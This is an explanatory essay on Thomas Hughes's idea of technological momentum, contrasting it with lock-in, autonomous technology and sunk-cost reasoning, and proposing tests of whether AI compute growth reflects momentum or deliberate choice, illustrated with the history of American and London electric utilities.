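# Technological momentum and the growth of AI computing

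## What is technological momentum, and why apply it to AI computing?

Technological momentum is the tendency of a large, established technical system to keep growing in the same direction and to resist attempts to stop or redirect it. The term comes from the American historian Thomas P. Hughes. *Thomas P. Hughes*, a set of memorials from the Society for the History of Technology, credits him with much of the vocabulary that historians of technology now use. Hughes traced momentum to facilities and equipment that a company has already paid for, staff whose skills suit one kind of work, and the firms, agencies and schools that grow up around them.

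The idea is relevant to AI because companies are building AI computing capacity at a rate with few precedents. If this construction has momentum in Hughes's sense, it might continue even if the people directing it changed their minds. Without momentum, it continues because they keep choosing it, and they could choose otherwise.

### From ammonia to petrol

Hughes introduced technological momentum in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry, which *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) describes in detail. In December 1933, when Hitler had been chancellor for less than a year, the chemical combine IG Farben signed a contract to supply the German government with petrol made from coal. After the Second World War, prosecutors at Nuremberg cited the contract in charging Farben's officials with conspiracy, but the tribunal did not uphold the charge. Hughes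 wanted to point to a cause that most historians had left out, without trying to refute the charge. That cause began with ammonia, about twenty years before the contract.

Before the First World War, BASF, which later became part of IG Farben, had learned to make ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high temperature and pressure. Ammonia is used to make both fertiliser and explosives, and wartime demand turned the new process into a very large industry. By the armistice, BASF had vessels and compressors that could handle hydrogen at pressures few other firms had worked with, and chemists and engineers who had spent years learning to run them.

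The market for explosives disappeared when the war ended. Fertiliser used some of the capacity but, in Hughes's account, did not keep the specialists fully occupied, so they looked for other uses for high-pressure hydrogen. They turned next to methanol, which BASF began producing commercially in 1923 by combining hydrogen with carbon monoxide in similar equipment. After methanol, they turned to making liquid fuel by adding hydrogen to coal under pressure. Germany had plenty of coal and almost no domestic crude oil. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, explains that liquid fuels were attractive because they burned more cleanly than coal, held more energy and were easier to handle, and because petroleum was clearly the fuel of the future.

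Farben started building a plant at Leuna, in central Germany, in 1926 to make petrol from coal by hydrogenation. By late 1929 it produced 70,000 tons a year, which disappointed the executives, and by 1931 it produced 100,000. The Depression then ruined the market, leaving Farben with a huge plant and no profitable outlet. Some of its senior managers were technical men who regarded hydrogenation as their own. Hughes wrote that the technology "hung heavily upon the corporation that developed it". In 1933 the new government wanted fuel for rearmament, and Farben wanted to keep Leuna running.

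He divided the momentum into a drive to produce and a drive to create. The distinction is useful because the two drives can act separately. The move into methanol looks mostly like the drive to create, because skilled people with too little to do found a new problem that suited them. The 1933 contract looks mostly like the drive to produce, since by then the plant existed and its output needed a buyer.

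Momentum is hard to isolate in this case, because a company in a slump has an obvious reason to accept a government customer anyway. Hughes himself said that economic and political factors acted alongside the technology, but he argued that, under the same conditions, the firm would have had much less reason to agree without Leuna and its staff. The outcome mattered because, according to the Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry*, the hydrogenation works kept Germany fighting in the Second World War.

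Some readers took Hughes to be making a stronger claim. The historian Eugene Ferguson read the article as saying that a technical system has its own logic, which pushes technologists towards a determined result. Shields thinks the article's closing paragraph invites that reading because it depicts a company driven by a power it neither understood nor controlled. Hughes spent much of the next twenty-five years distancing himself from that reading.

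### Young systems and mature systems

In *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification, Hughes attributed momentum to whole systems rather than to individual technologies such as hydrogenation, as he had before. Historians and sociologists call such a system a large technical system, meaning equipment, firms, regulators, finance and trained people that work together as a unit. They have never agreed on a strict definition, so *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) lists attributes instead. These systems are social as well as technical, very large, and capital-intensive. Someone coordinates them towards a goal, and their design varies from place to place. Mature ones are also hard to change. In *Momentum*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg gives the airline industry as an example. Aircraft are of little use without airports designed for them,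 pilots and mechanics trained on them, and rules for sharing the airspace.

Hughes took the comparison with physics quite literally, describing a system as having mass (its machines and structures), velocity (its rate of growth) and direction (its goals). He added sources of momentum that fit the physics less well, such as professionals whose skills apply mainly to that system, and the companies, government agencies, professional societies and colleges that shape it and depend on it. A durable structure can also attract new activity. Hughes compared the dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama to a magnetic field because over the years it drew plans and projects that suited its characteristics.

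Two processes help such systems grow. Managers expand the system by bringing outside sources of uncertainty under their control, for instance by buying suppliers. Growth also creates technical problems that draw in more effort. Hughes called a component that lags and holds back the rest a reverse salient, after the military term for a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) illustrates this with ships. Iron hulls and electric motors replaced wood and steam-powered devices, but their magnetic fields caused compass errors, which longer-range guns made more serious. By the eve of the First World War, inventors including Elmer Sperry had produced the gyrocompass, which does not rely on magnetism. As long as someone keeps improving one part of a system, other parts fall behind and need work.

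Hughes described a rough sequence of phases. An inventor or entrepreneur develops something new, and then others carry it to new places, a step he called technology transfer. The system grows in scale and scope, acquires momentum, and takes on a regional or national style that reflects local geography, law and values. The phases overlap, and Sovacool and colleagues stress that Hughes did not think they always followed in order.

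Hughes took a position between two schools of thought on how technology and society influence each other. Technological determinists hold that technology is the ultimate cause of social change, while social constructionists hold that social interests shape technology. A standard constructionist example is the early bicycle. Sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different machines, producers offered different designs, and the relative power of those groups determined which design survived. In a 1994 essay, Hughes argued that each school describes part of a system's life. Society does most of the shaping while a system is young, and the system increasingly shapes society as it gains momentum, although influence never runs entirely one way.

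He insisted that momentum has limits. "Technological systems, even after prolonged growth and consolidation, do not become autonomous", he wrote in 1987. Fuel shortages had changed the design of American cars, and the accident at Three Mile Island had set back nuclear power. It took the Great Depression to break the power of EBASCO, an American electric utility holding company of the 1920s. In a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he recalled how British local governments had delayed large electric power systems for years because the systems threatened their authority. Sovacool and colleagues extend his sequence to cover such cases. A mature system may adapt and stay under the same control, others may contest that control, and the system may decline, as electric streetcars did in the United States.

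Hughes never offered a way to measure momentum. In 1994 he declined to define it formally and said he would define it through examples. Shields proposes recording a system's net momentum, its goals and the forces acting on it in a "momentum profile", but this too relies on the historian's judgement. The risk is that a historian treats continued growth as proof of momentum and then uses momentum to explain the growth. An account like that of Leuna avoids this circular reasoning by naming the plant, the people and the unsold capacity that pushed the firm on, which a historian can look for separately from the growth itself.

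### How lock-in differs

Economists have a related idea called lock-in, in which earlier adoption makes switching to an alternative too costly or unattractive, even if the alternative would have been as good or better. W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of lock-in, which he circulated as a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

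In the model, people arrive at a market one at a time, and each must choose technology A or technology B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because users and makers learn from experience. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, writes out the choice facing someone who naturally prefers B. She gets $a_S + s\,n_A$ from A and $b_S + s\,n_B$ from B, where $a_S$ and $b_S$ are the values she would place on each with no other users, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $s$ is the value that each earlier adopter adds. She chooses A in spite of her own taste once

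$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

Suppose a buyer prefers technology B to technology A by 2 units, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value for her. She buys B while A leads by fewer than 20 adopters (2 divided by 0.1), is indifferent at exactly 20, and buys A at 21 or more. Buyers who already preferred A also buy it, so from then on A's lead can only grow. B can win the market in the same way if the people who prefer A do so by the same margin.

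Until one side reaches the threshold, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. Both start with the same chance of taking the whole market. If A gets ten adopters ahead, its chance rises to about three in four, even though it has gained nothing over B except adopters. Early chance therefore decides the result, and the better technology may lose.

In the same example, small subsidies stop working as A's lead grows. When A leads by 21, a subsidy to B of slightly more than 0.1 units would win back the next buyer who prefers B. When A leads by 100, its larger following is worth 10 units to her and her own preference only 2, so the subsidy has to exceed 8. Arthur used the QWERTY keyboard as an illustration. A typewriter maker arranged the letters to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers then bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers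 taught it, and it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Economists still dispute how often markets have settled on an inferior product in this way.

Lock-in explains which technology people use, but not why they would want ever more of it. That question cannot arise in Arthur's model, because every new arrival has to adopt something and the supply of arrivals never runs out. A locked-in technology can stay unchanged, as the QWERTY layout has for well over a century. Momentum concerns expansion. BASF's engineers had capacity and skills to spare, so they sought and found new products; they were not stuck with an inferior way of making ammonia. For AI, lock-in might help explain why developers keep buying one company's chips, but something else must explain why they buy several times as many every few years.

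### How autonomous technology differs

A much stronger claim is that technical development follows its own course, beyond any human direction. Its most famous advocate was the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who used "technique" to mean every standardised procedure for reaching a result by the one best method, in offices, schools and governments as much as in factories. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) wrote of the technical world as a whole: "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided."

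Ellul argued, roughly, that people treat their goals as settled and put their effort into finding better means. They judge the means by efficiency, which they can measure, and gradually stop discussing the goals, since those can't be measured. When a decision comes up, the person in charge adopts the method already measured to perform best. Ellul denied that this was a choice, since a machine could have made the same selection.

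Even Ellul set limits to this. He accepted that human beings desire, think and decide at every step, and in a later book, *The Technological System*, he granted that no technology can develop outside a particular economic, political and intellectual setting. The American political theorist Langdon Winner built a more careful version on such qualifications. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) points out that nobody has claimed that the car literally drives itself. For him, the problem is the relation between driver and car, which often differs from the simple picture of a person who chooses a goal and then picks up a tool.

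Winner's main contribution here is the idea of reverse adaptation: "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". In one of his examples, the college entrance tests of the day could record only what students marked in pencilled squares, so schools concentrated on the skills those tests could measure, and teachers began to worry that pupils could no longer write. Similarly, a general wish to get around becomes a wish to own a car, and then a wish to maintain roads and everything else that cars need.

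Reverse adaptation makes it harder to tell who is in control. In Hughes's German case, the existing plant narrowed the options of managers who might have preferred others. In Winner's cases, nobody feels constrained, because the system has changed what people want. An executive's sincere wish for a larger data centre therefore does not show that she is steering the system, since she may have come to measure success by the one thing her organisation is equipped to build.

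Hughes disagreed with Ellul mainly about how general and how strong the effect is. Ellul described a condition of modern society as a whole and saw no way out of it. Hughes used momentum to describe a particular system at a particular time, with causes that a historian can list, and it weakens when those causes weaken. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), a post about his work on the blog Understanding Society, says that the technology does not drive itself.

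### Compute scaling

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for the computing capacity used to make and run AI models. People measure it in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical power. A modern language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, have it predict each next fragment, and adjust the parameters to make the prediction a little better. Later stages of training reward the model for completing tasks well. After training, answering each user's question takes further compute.

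As a rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments, therefore needs around 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One advanced AI chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take more than 450 years to complete them. Ten thousand such chips working together would take between two and three weeks.

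That is why developers need data centres, buildings that house many thousands of chips with the networking, cooling and electricity supply to run them as one machine. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Google also designs its own. Large technology companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta build many of the data centres, and specialised operators build others. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from firms like these. Electric utilities, lenders, construction firms and local planning authorities are also involved, so the whole fits any of the usual descriptions of a large technical system.

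Compute scaling is the practice of improving AI by using ever more compute, together with the construction this requires. Developers adopted it because, over many years, models trained with more compute generally turned out more capable. In *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At that rate, training a frontier model takes 256 to 625 times as much compute as it did four years before. Better chips and longer training runs supply part of the increase, but the rest requires more chips, and therefore more buildings and electricity.

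AI computing clearly has several of the ingredients of momentum that Hughes identified, including expensive specialised plant and engineers whose careers depend on its growth. Another important ingredient, durable equipment, is weaker. A dam lasts for generations, but an AI chip loses much of its value within several years as better ones appear, so companies must repeatedly decide whether to buy new hardware, and could stop each time. Rivalry between companies and between countries might discourage any one of them from stopping. That would be a different cause from momentum, though the two could look alike from outside.

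Beliefs about technology may matter as well. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. An executive who regards larger training runs as inevitable will order the chips for them, and the order helps to make the belief true. No plant or contract compels her to order them, and she could in principle be persuaded otherwise.

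Growth figures alone cannot show which of these explanations is right, because compute would rise just as fast under any of them while the people in charge still want it to. We can distinguish the explanations only when growth departs from what those people want. We therefore need to ask whether compute would keep growing if they no longer wanted it to, the same question that arose about Leuna in 1933.

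## How could momentum be told apart from deliberate choice?

Growth figures alone are not enough to tell momentum from deliberate choice. The question is also ambiguous, because the claim that a system grows independently of its decision makers could mean any of three things.

In its most literal sense, momentum means that nobody decides. Software that rents extra servers whenever traffic rises comes close, since no one approves each server, although somebody wrote the rule and could change it. Large construction projects hardly ever proceed this way, because somebody has to sign for the land, the equipment and the loan. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar point about technology in general, using an image from the historian Alex Roland. An invention opens a door, but people made the invention and decide whether to walk through.

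It could also mean that many people each decide a small part of the total, and none of them can change it alone. If one skipper chooses to keep her boat in port, she leaves more fish for the rest of the fleet, so the total catch hardly changes. Together, the skippers can control the catch if they reach an agreement or a government sets a quota.

Momentum could also mean that earlier decisions bind later ones. A new chief executive who would never have ordered a data centre may inherit a contract for one. Some people create such constraints on purpose. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed. By the time protesters challenged the licence, the executive said, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would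 stop construction.

In Hughes's momentum, mostly, earlier decisions bind later ones, if we count training specialists and founding institutions as decisions. The fleet's problem is rivalry. One industry can have both problems, but they need different remedies, because an agreement among rivals does not cancel a contract already signed, and rivalry continues after the contract expires.

### When finishing makes sense

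A past decision can bind a manager without compelling her, simply by changing which option pays best. Suppose a company has spent $6 billion on a $10 billion data centre. It must pay another $4 billion to finish, or a $1 billion fee to cancel, and nobody would buy the half-built site. Finishing therefore costs $3 billion more than cancelling, and it is worthwhile if the centre will earn more than $3 billion over its life, after running costs. Before construction began, the same centre was worth building only if it would earn more than $10 billion. In general, if $V$ is what the finished centre will earn, $R$ the remaining bill and $F$ the cancellation fee, the company should finish when

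$$V - R > -F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad V > R - F.$$

If the company expected to take in $12 billion when it started and now expects $5 billion, it should still finish, because it would lose $5 billion overall by finishing and $7 billion by cancelling. But it should not start another such project.

Each dollar the company pays towards construction lowers the threshold by a dollar. With the same fee and nothing yet spent, the threshold is $9 billion. When only $1 billion remains to pay, the threshold is zero, so the company should finish even a centre that will earn almost nothing. But if a buyer would pay $2 billion for the half-built site, the threshold in the original example rises from $3 billion to $5 billion.

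In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, the economist Avinash Dixit (1989) studied a related problem, in which a firm can enter or leave a business while the price of its product moves unpredictably. He treated an idle firm as holding an option to enter and an active firm as holding an option to leave. Suppose a plant costs $500 to build, $100 a year to run and $100 to close, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. By a simple calculation, the firm should build when its yearly income exceeds $150 (running costs plus interest on the building cost) and close when income falls below $90 (running costs minus interest on the closing cost). Dixit showed that a sensible firm builds only at some income above $150 and closes only at some income below $90, because prices may turn and both moves are expensive to reverse.

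Between those two points, the outcome depends on whether the plant has already been built. At an income of $120, the owner of an existing plant keeps it open, but the owner of an empty site doesn't build, although both see the same market. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause, and Dixit found it to be significant even when the unrecoverable costs were small. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that the gap tends to widen as those costs grow, and that established firms become more likely to leave when bad conditions tend to last.

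These calculations explain why a company finishes what it has started and keeps running what it owns, but not why it would start something new when the forecast no longer justifies it. Such commitments can keep a system growing only until the company has completed its existing orders. Any growth after that requires new decisions, which need another explanation.

### When people carry on too long

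The inequality above does not include the $6 billion already spent. A manager who treats that money, which she cannot recover, as a reason to continue is committing the sunk-cost fallacy. From outside, she is hard to tell apart from a manager who has done the sum correctly.

Arkes and Blumer tested for the sunk cost fallacy by asking American college students to imagine that they ran an aviation company. In one version, the company had nearly finished a $10 million project to build a plane that radar could not detect. A rival then began selling one that was faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 would still have spent the last tenth of the money. In another version, the company had spent nothing and had $1 million available for such a plane, and only 10 of 60 students said yes. Students might have thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, so the researchers asked again with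 a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

That looks like a very large effect, but neither comparison fully isolates it. Only students in the first version could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, and a few of them may have been doing the data-centre calculation. That is unlikely to explain most of the gap, though, given how much better the rival's plane was.

Arkes and Blumer avoided the problem by randomly varying the price of season tickets at a university theatre. Buyers either paid the full $15 or received a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with about 3.3 in each discount group, even though attending now cost all of them the same. Over the last five plays, there was no significant difference. The analysis included only 54 people, so this is modest evidence of a small, temporary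 effect.

Escalation of commitment is the related tendency of people to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves. The psychologist Barry Staw reported it in 1976. Some of his participants played a financial executive who gave $10 million to one of two product lines, learned how both had done over five years, and then divided another $20 million between them. Others were told that someone else had made the first choice, and only divided the $20 million. Participants gave far more to a failing line if they had picked it themselves.

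Later attempts to replicate Staw's result have been less successful. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), repeated the exercise with 365 people and found that personal responsibility made no difference. Participants put more money into whichever line was doing better. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw asked those responsible to justify their first choice, which might have affected the result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their method in advance, found partial support for Staw.

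The broader evidence on sunk costs is also mixed. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, but 23 per cent kept the worse ticket. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, still call the effect "empirically elusive". Some people seem to show the effect some of the time, but it is too unreliable to assume of a particular board of directors. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples come from organisations, and that causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does.

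A bias of this kind belongs to a person, so it should weaken when someone else takes over. Momentum in Hughes's sense should persist, because the new manager inherits the same plant, staff and contracts.

### Five tests

Momentum and choice lead us to expect different things in at least five places where we can look.

| Test | If the system has momentum | If people keep choosing growth |
|---|---|---|
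| Response to bad news | New projects continue after expected returns fall | New projects dry up, and only part-built ones continue |
| Cost of stopping | Stopping is expensive, and becomes more so as the system matures | Stopping is affordable, and people continue anyway |
| Stated wishes against actions | Leaders want less growth than they deliver | Leaders deliver roughly the growth they want |
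| Effect of interventions on the total | Growth moves elsewhere or soon recovers | The total falls by about the amount blocked |
| Comparison across decision makers | Similar systems grow alike under different leaders | Growth differs with the leaders' aims |

Bad news is probably the most informative of these, but its effect appears in new orders much earlier than in total spending. Suppose a company starts one $10 billion data centre every January and pays for each in equal parts over three years, so that it always has three under way and spends $10 billion a year. If it loses all faith in the business and starts no more, it still spends about $6.7 billion in the next year and $3.3 billion in the year after that. An observer who saw only the spending might conclude that the company could not stop, even though it had stopped starting new data centres at once. It also matters whether the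 people in charge believed the bad news and expected it to last, since it is sensible for Dixit's firm to wait out a slump that may be temporary.

Shutting down a working data centre throws away its future income, whereas declining to build the next one may cost nothing. An industry can therefore be very hard to shut down but quite easy to hold at its present size, and the second is what matters for the question of growth. Cancelling a project may also save shareholders money but end the career of the manager who cancels it, in which case the company's accounts understate the resistance to stopping. Even when stopping would cause large losses, those losses may not be why people continue. They may want to continue anyway, or, like the nuclear executive, they may have deliberately set things up so that stopping would cause those losses. In that last case, the commitment does bind whoever comes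 later, even though someone originally chose it.

The third test requires evidence of what people want that is separate from what they do. Economists often infer preferences from behaviour, but by that method nobody could ever build more than they wanted, so the test could not detect momentum even where it existed. Speeches are weak evidence because an executive may gain from sounding worried while expanding. Private documents are better, as are resignations and other acts that involve personal sacrifice. Wishes may also be conditional. An executive who would slow down if competitors did may still build at full speed, which points to rivalry as the cause. The test could also miss momentum if Winner is right that people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. Leaders inside a system with a great deal of momentum would then sincerely want what it produces, and the test would show no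 gap between their wishes and their actions.

Interventions, such as refused permits, are the nearest thing to an experiment. If a county refuses permission for 100 megawatts of data centres and developers build 80 of those megawatts elsewhere, the refusal reduced the total by 20. A high rate of replacement suggests that no single authority controls the total, but it does not prove momentum. If chips are the scarce input, blocking one site frees chips for another, and the total stays the same even though every builder is choosing freely. An early count would also exaggerate the effect of the refusal, because a project that moves may take two years to reappear.

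An intervention can succeed even when a system has momentum. Hughes always allowed that a big enough shock could break a mature system, so a test for momentum should compare the size of the intervention with the size of the response. That response may also change as a system grows. Jedlička criticises several forecasts of AI's future for including only feedback that reinforces a trend. Technological change has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, and growth that nobody opposed while it was small may meet considerable opposition later.

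Staw's experiment compared decision makers cleanly because he assigned responsibility himself, but in historical cases leaders are not assigned at random. A board that wants expansion appoints a chief executive who wants it too, so growth that continues under a successor may show only that the board's aims have not changed. Firms facing the same prices and customers may also grow alike because each sensibly reached the same conclusion. Differences in growth are just as hard to interpret. Jedlička expects AI to develop at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ, and that could happen even if the leaders of all three wanted the same thing. The best comparisons are between systems of similar age, in similar markets, where leadership changed for a reason unrelated to growth, but there are few of these.

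Several of these weaknesses affect only one test, so agreement among the tests is stronger evidence than a striking result on any one. The tests also help distinguish rivalry from binding commitments. If rivalry sustains growth, a blocked project should reappear under another company's name, and growth should slow if all the rivals stop together. If binding commitments sustain it, growth should slow when the contracts run out, whatever the rivals do.

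### Does momentum explain anything?

Some historians doubt that momentum explains much, and Shields notes that Buchanan questioned it in 1991. The word may only rename a technology's persistence without explaining it. Hughes's account of Leuna avoided this circularity by naming the causes of the persistence.

For systems in general, one can tell momentum from deliberate choice by listing the mechanisms of momentum in advance. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on how past events shape later outcomes, lists three conditions that the economic historian Paul David set out in the 1980s. The parts of the system must fit together technically, using a common technique must become more rewarding as its use spreads, and the investment must be hard to reverse. Railway gauge meets all three, and new lines nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers preferred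 another.

A system that met all three conditions and then stopped as soon as its managers lost interest would count against this kind of explanation. The reply does concede that the mechanisms provide most of the explanation. The word "momentum" adds Hughes's claim that these mechanisms accumulate, which leads to a further testable prediction that the same shock should deflect an old system less than a young one.

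The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object on different grounds. They accept that the past constrains the present but question why that should be a problem. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence. In the mildest, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a factory picks a power system that it will use for decades and considers those long-term effects when choosing. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the strongest, people passed over a feasible alternative that they could have known was better.

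Liebowitz and Margolis's main example is the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta. If the formats were equally good, VHS's victory was arbitrary and harmless. If Beta proved better only later, its defeat was bad luck. A real failure would require that buyers could have known Beta was better and that some practical arrangement could have moved them to it together. If such an arrangement would have cost more than it gained, they say, the alternative was never feasible and there was no error to correct. They argue that writers on lock-in collect evidence for the milder cases, which are common, and then draw conclusions that only the strongest case would support.

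The same reasoning applies to old equipment. A firm will reasonably keep using an inferior machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one. Similarly, a company that finishes the half-built data centre for $5 billion of earnings regrets having started, but finishing is now its best option, and a regulator who forced it to cancel would add to the loss.

This is a strong argument against treating every persistent technology as a market failure, and David accepts part of it. His *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* shows that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and his *Path Dependence, Its Critics and the Quest for 'Historical Economics'* (2000) separates testing for path dependence from judging its economic importance. But this separation also limits the criticism here, because whether past decisions are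 driving a system's growth is a question of fact that we can answer before deciding whether the growth is wasteful.

Liebowitz and Margolis define an avoidable error by total benefit to society, so finishing a project could be in a company's interest even though society would have done better without it. Their definition also requires that a better alternative was feasible, which raises a harder problem. Suppose ten companies would all prefer to build less, but each builds because the others do, and an agreement among them would cost more to negotiate and police than it would save. By this definition there is no avoidable error, because no better alternative was feasible. The ten companies would still be building more than any of them wanted, and none of them could change that alone.

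## Why did electric utilities keep building larger plants, and why did they stop?

American electric utilities grew quickly for decades and then slowed abruptly, so we can apply the five tests to both the growth and its end. According to the American Physical Society, electricity sales rose by an average of 7.5 per cent a year from 1963 to 1973, fast enough to double in a decade. In *Fifteen years later*, a postscript to his history of the industry, Hirsh (2013) puts growth from 1973 to 2012 at about 2 per cent a year. Consumption therefore roughly doubled over those thirty-nine years, whereas at 7 per cent a year it would have grown fourteenfold.

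### Insull and the load factor

Samuel Insull came to the United States from England in 1881 to be Thomas Edison's secretary, and in 1892 he took over a small electricity supplier in Chicago. Within three decades he had absorbed about twenty competitors and controlled the city's whole market. *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of Hughes's book *American Genesis*, explains why he expanded.

Utilities could not store electricity economically, so they needed enough generators for the busiest moment of the year, usually a dark winter evening when factories, trams and lamps were all running. For the rest of the time much of that equipment stood idle while the company went on paying interest on it. Interest and similar charges made up most of the cost of electricity, so the cost of each unit depended on how busy the generators were. Engineers measure this with the load factor, the average output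 as a share of capacity. (Strictly, they divide by peak demand, which comes to the same thing when a utility has no spare plant.)

Suppose a utility owns a 100-megawatt station that costs $10 million a year in fixed charges, plus 1 cent of fuel for each kilowatt-hour. Its customers use 100 megawatts for eight hours every evening and only 10 megawatts for the other sixteen hours. The average is 40 megawatts, so the load factor is 40 per cent. If $F$ is the yearly fixed cost, $K$ the capacity in kilowatts, $L$ the load factor and $f$ the cost of fuel per kilowatt-hour, then each kilowatt-hour costs

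$$c = f + \frac{F}{8760\,K\,L},$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Here that comes to about 3.9 cents. Now a chemical works agrees to take 45 megawatts during the sixteen quiet hours. The load factor rises to 70 per cent and the cost falls to about 2.6 cents, although the utility has not bought any equipment. It gains from any price above the 1 cent it pays for fuel, so it can offer the works a bargain. At 1.5 cents, the works would contribute about $1.3 million a year towards the fixed charges.

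Insull did much to attract customers who used power at different times. He varied his prices to draw those who would use it at quiet times, and in 1909 he opened an Electric Shop that sold irons and fans on one floor and displayed motor-driven machinery on another. He also extended his territory, because a larger area was more likely to contain customers with different habits. Hughes thought this search for variety was a major reason technical systems grow, and that critics who attributed expansion to greed alone overlooked it.

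Insull could supply more power in the quiet hours with the plant he already had. But lower costs allowed him to cut prices, which attracted households and businesses that also wanted power in the early evening. This raised peak demand, so the company needed more capacity. It bought steam turbines, which each produced much more power than the piston engines they replaced, at a lower cost per unit. Keeping a large turbine in use required a larger territory, so the company looked for still more customers. Its success also made its bonds easier to sell at lower interest, which further reduced the cost of electricity.

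Every step in this loop was a profitable decision at the time. Insull wanted the growth he got, so the test that compares wishes with actions shows no sign of momentum in the early years. But each decision added plants that made the next expansion more attractive.

### Regulators, holding companies and engineers

Insull campaigned for states to regulate electricity instead of cities and counties, because a state-regulated company could serve customers beyond the city limits. Under the system that emerged, a utility received a local monopoly, and a state commission set its prices to cover its costs and a permitted return on its capital.

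This arrangement could reward construction directly. If a commission allows an 8 per cent return on a $1 billion plant and the utility can raise the money at 7 per cent, shareholders gain $10 million a year from each such plant. If the cost of money rises to 9 per cent, they lose $10 million a year on each one instead. Commissions also set prices from past costs, so utilities typically earned more than the permitted return while costs were falling, according to the federal government's *National Energy Outlook* (1976). Few customers objected, because their prices were falling too.

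Small utilities had trouble raising money for large plants. A holding company, which owns controlling shares in other companies, could raise the money by selling its own shares and bonds to the public. It could also build their power stations and connect neighbouring systems, which gave the utilities a better mix of customers. Insull founded one, Middle West Utilities, in 1912. By the mid-1920s his companies supplied about four million customers with roughly an eighth of the electricity and gas Americans used.

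Colleges supplied the industry with engineers. The number of engineers in the United States grew from 45,000 in 1900 to 230,000 in 1930, and by 1928 electrical engineering courses enrolled 50 percent more students than the older civil and mechanical ones. Manufacturers gave the colleges laboratory equipment, hired their teachers as consultants and employed students part-time. A professor of chemical engineering wrote in 1928 that graduates' employers ultimately set the curriculum. A young engineer trained this way would have had little reason to question whether the country needed larger power stations.

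Insull's fall shows how little the system depended on him. In 1930 he paid $56 million to buy out Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier he suspected of planning a takeover, and borrowed much of the money from New York banks against shares in his investment trusts. Share prices plunged in 1931, the creditors took control, and in 1932 he resigned from more than sixty companies. Juries later acquitted him of fraud and other charges. All the electric and gas utilities he had managed survived, and American electricity consumption grew at 7 per cent a year for most of the period after the Second World War.

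Insull's replacement is among the closest historical cases to a change of leadership for reasons unrelated to growth. The industry's continued expansion under his successors counts against the idea that it grew because of one man's ambition. But it doesn't show that momentum kept the expansion going, because his successors also had falling costs and eager customers and might have made the same decision from scratch.

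### Chicago and London

Early in the twentieth century, Chicago had a single system with a few large turbine stations, a high load factor and low costs. Greater London, by Hughes's count, had 65 electrical utilities and 70 generating stations, which averaged little more than 5,000 kilowatts each. They used 49 types of supply system and ten frequencies, so a Londoner might use one kind of electricity at the office and two others at home. Costs were high, and people used little electricity compared with those in large American and German cities.

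Hughes traced the difference to Parliament, which passed a series of laws on electricity supply from 1882 onwards. These laws kept each undertaking within the territory of a local authority, which could then regulate it or buy it. The Institution of Electrical Engineers complained about "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin", meaning the parishes from which London's local governments had grown. Hughes found no evidence that British engineering was to blame. British universities taught much the same courses as American and German ones, and the small London stations had a reputation for excellent design.

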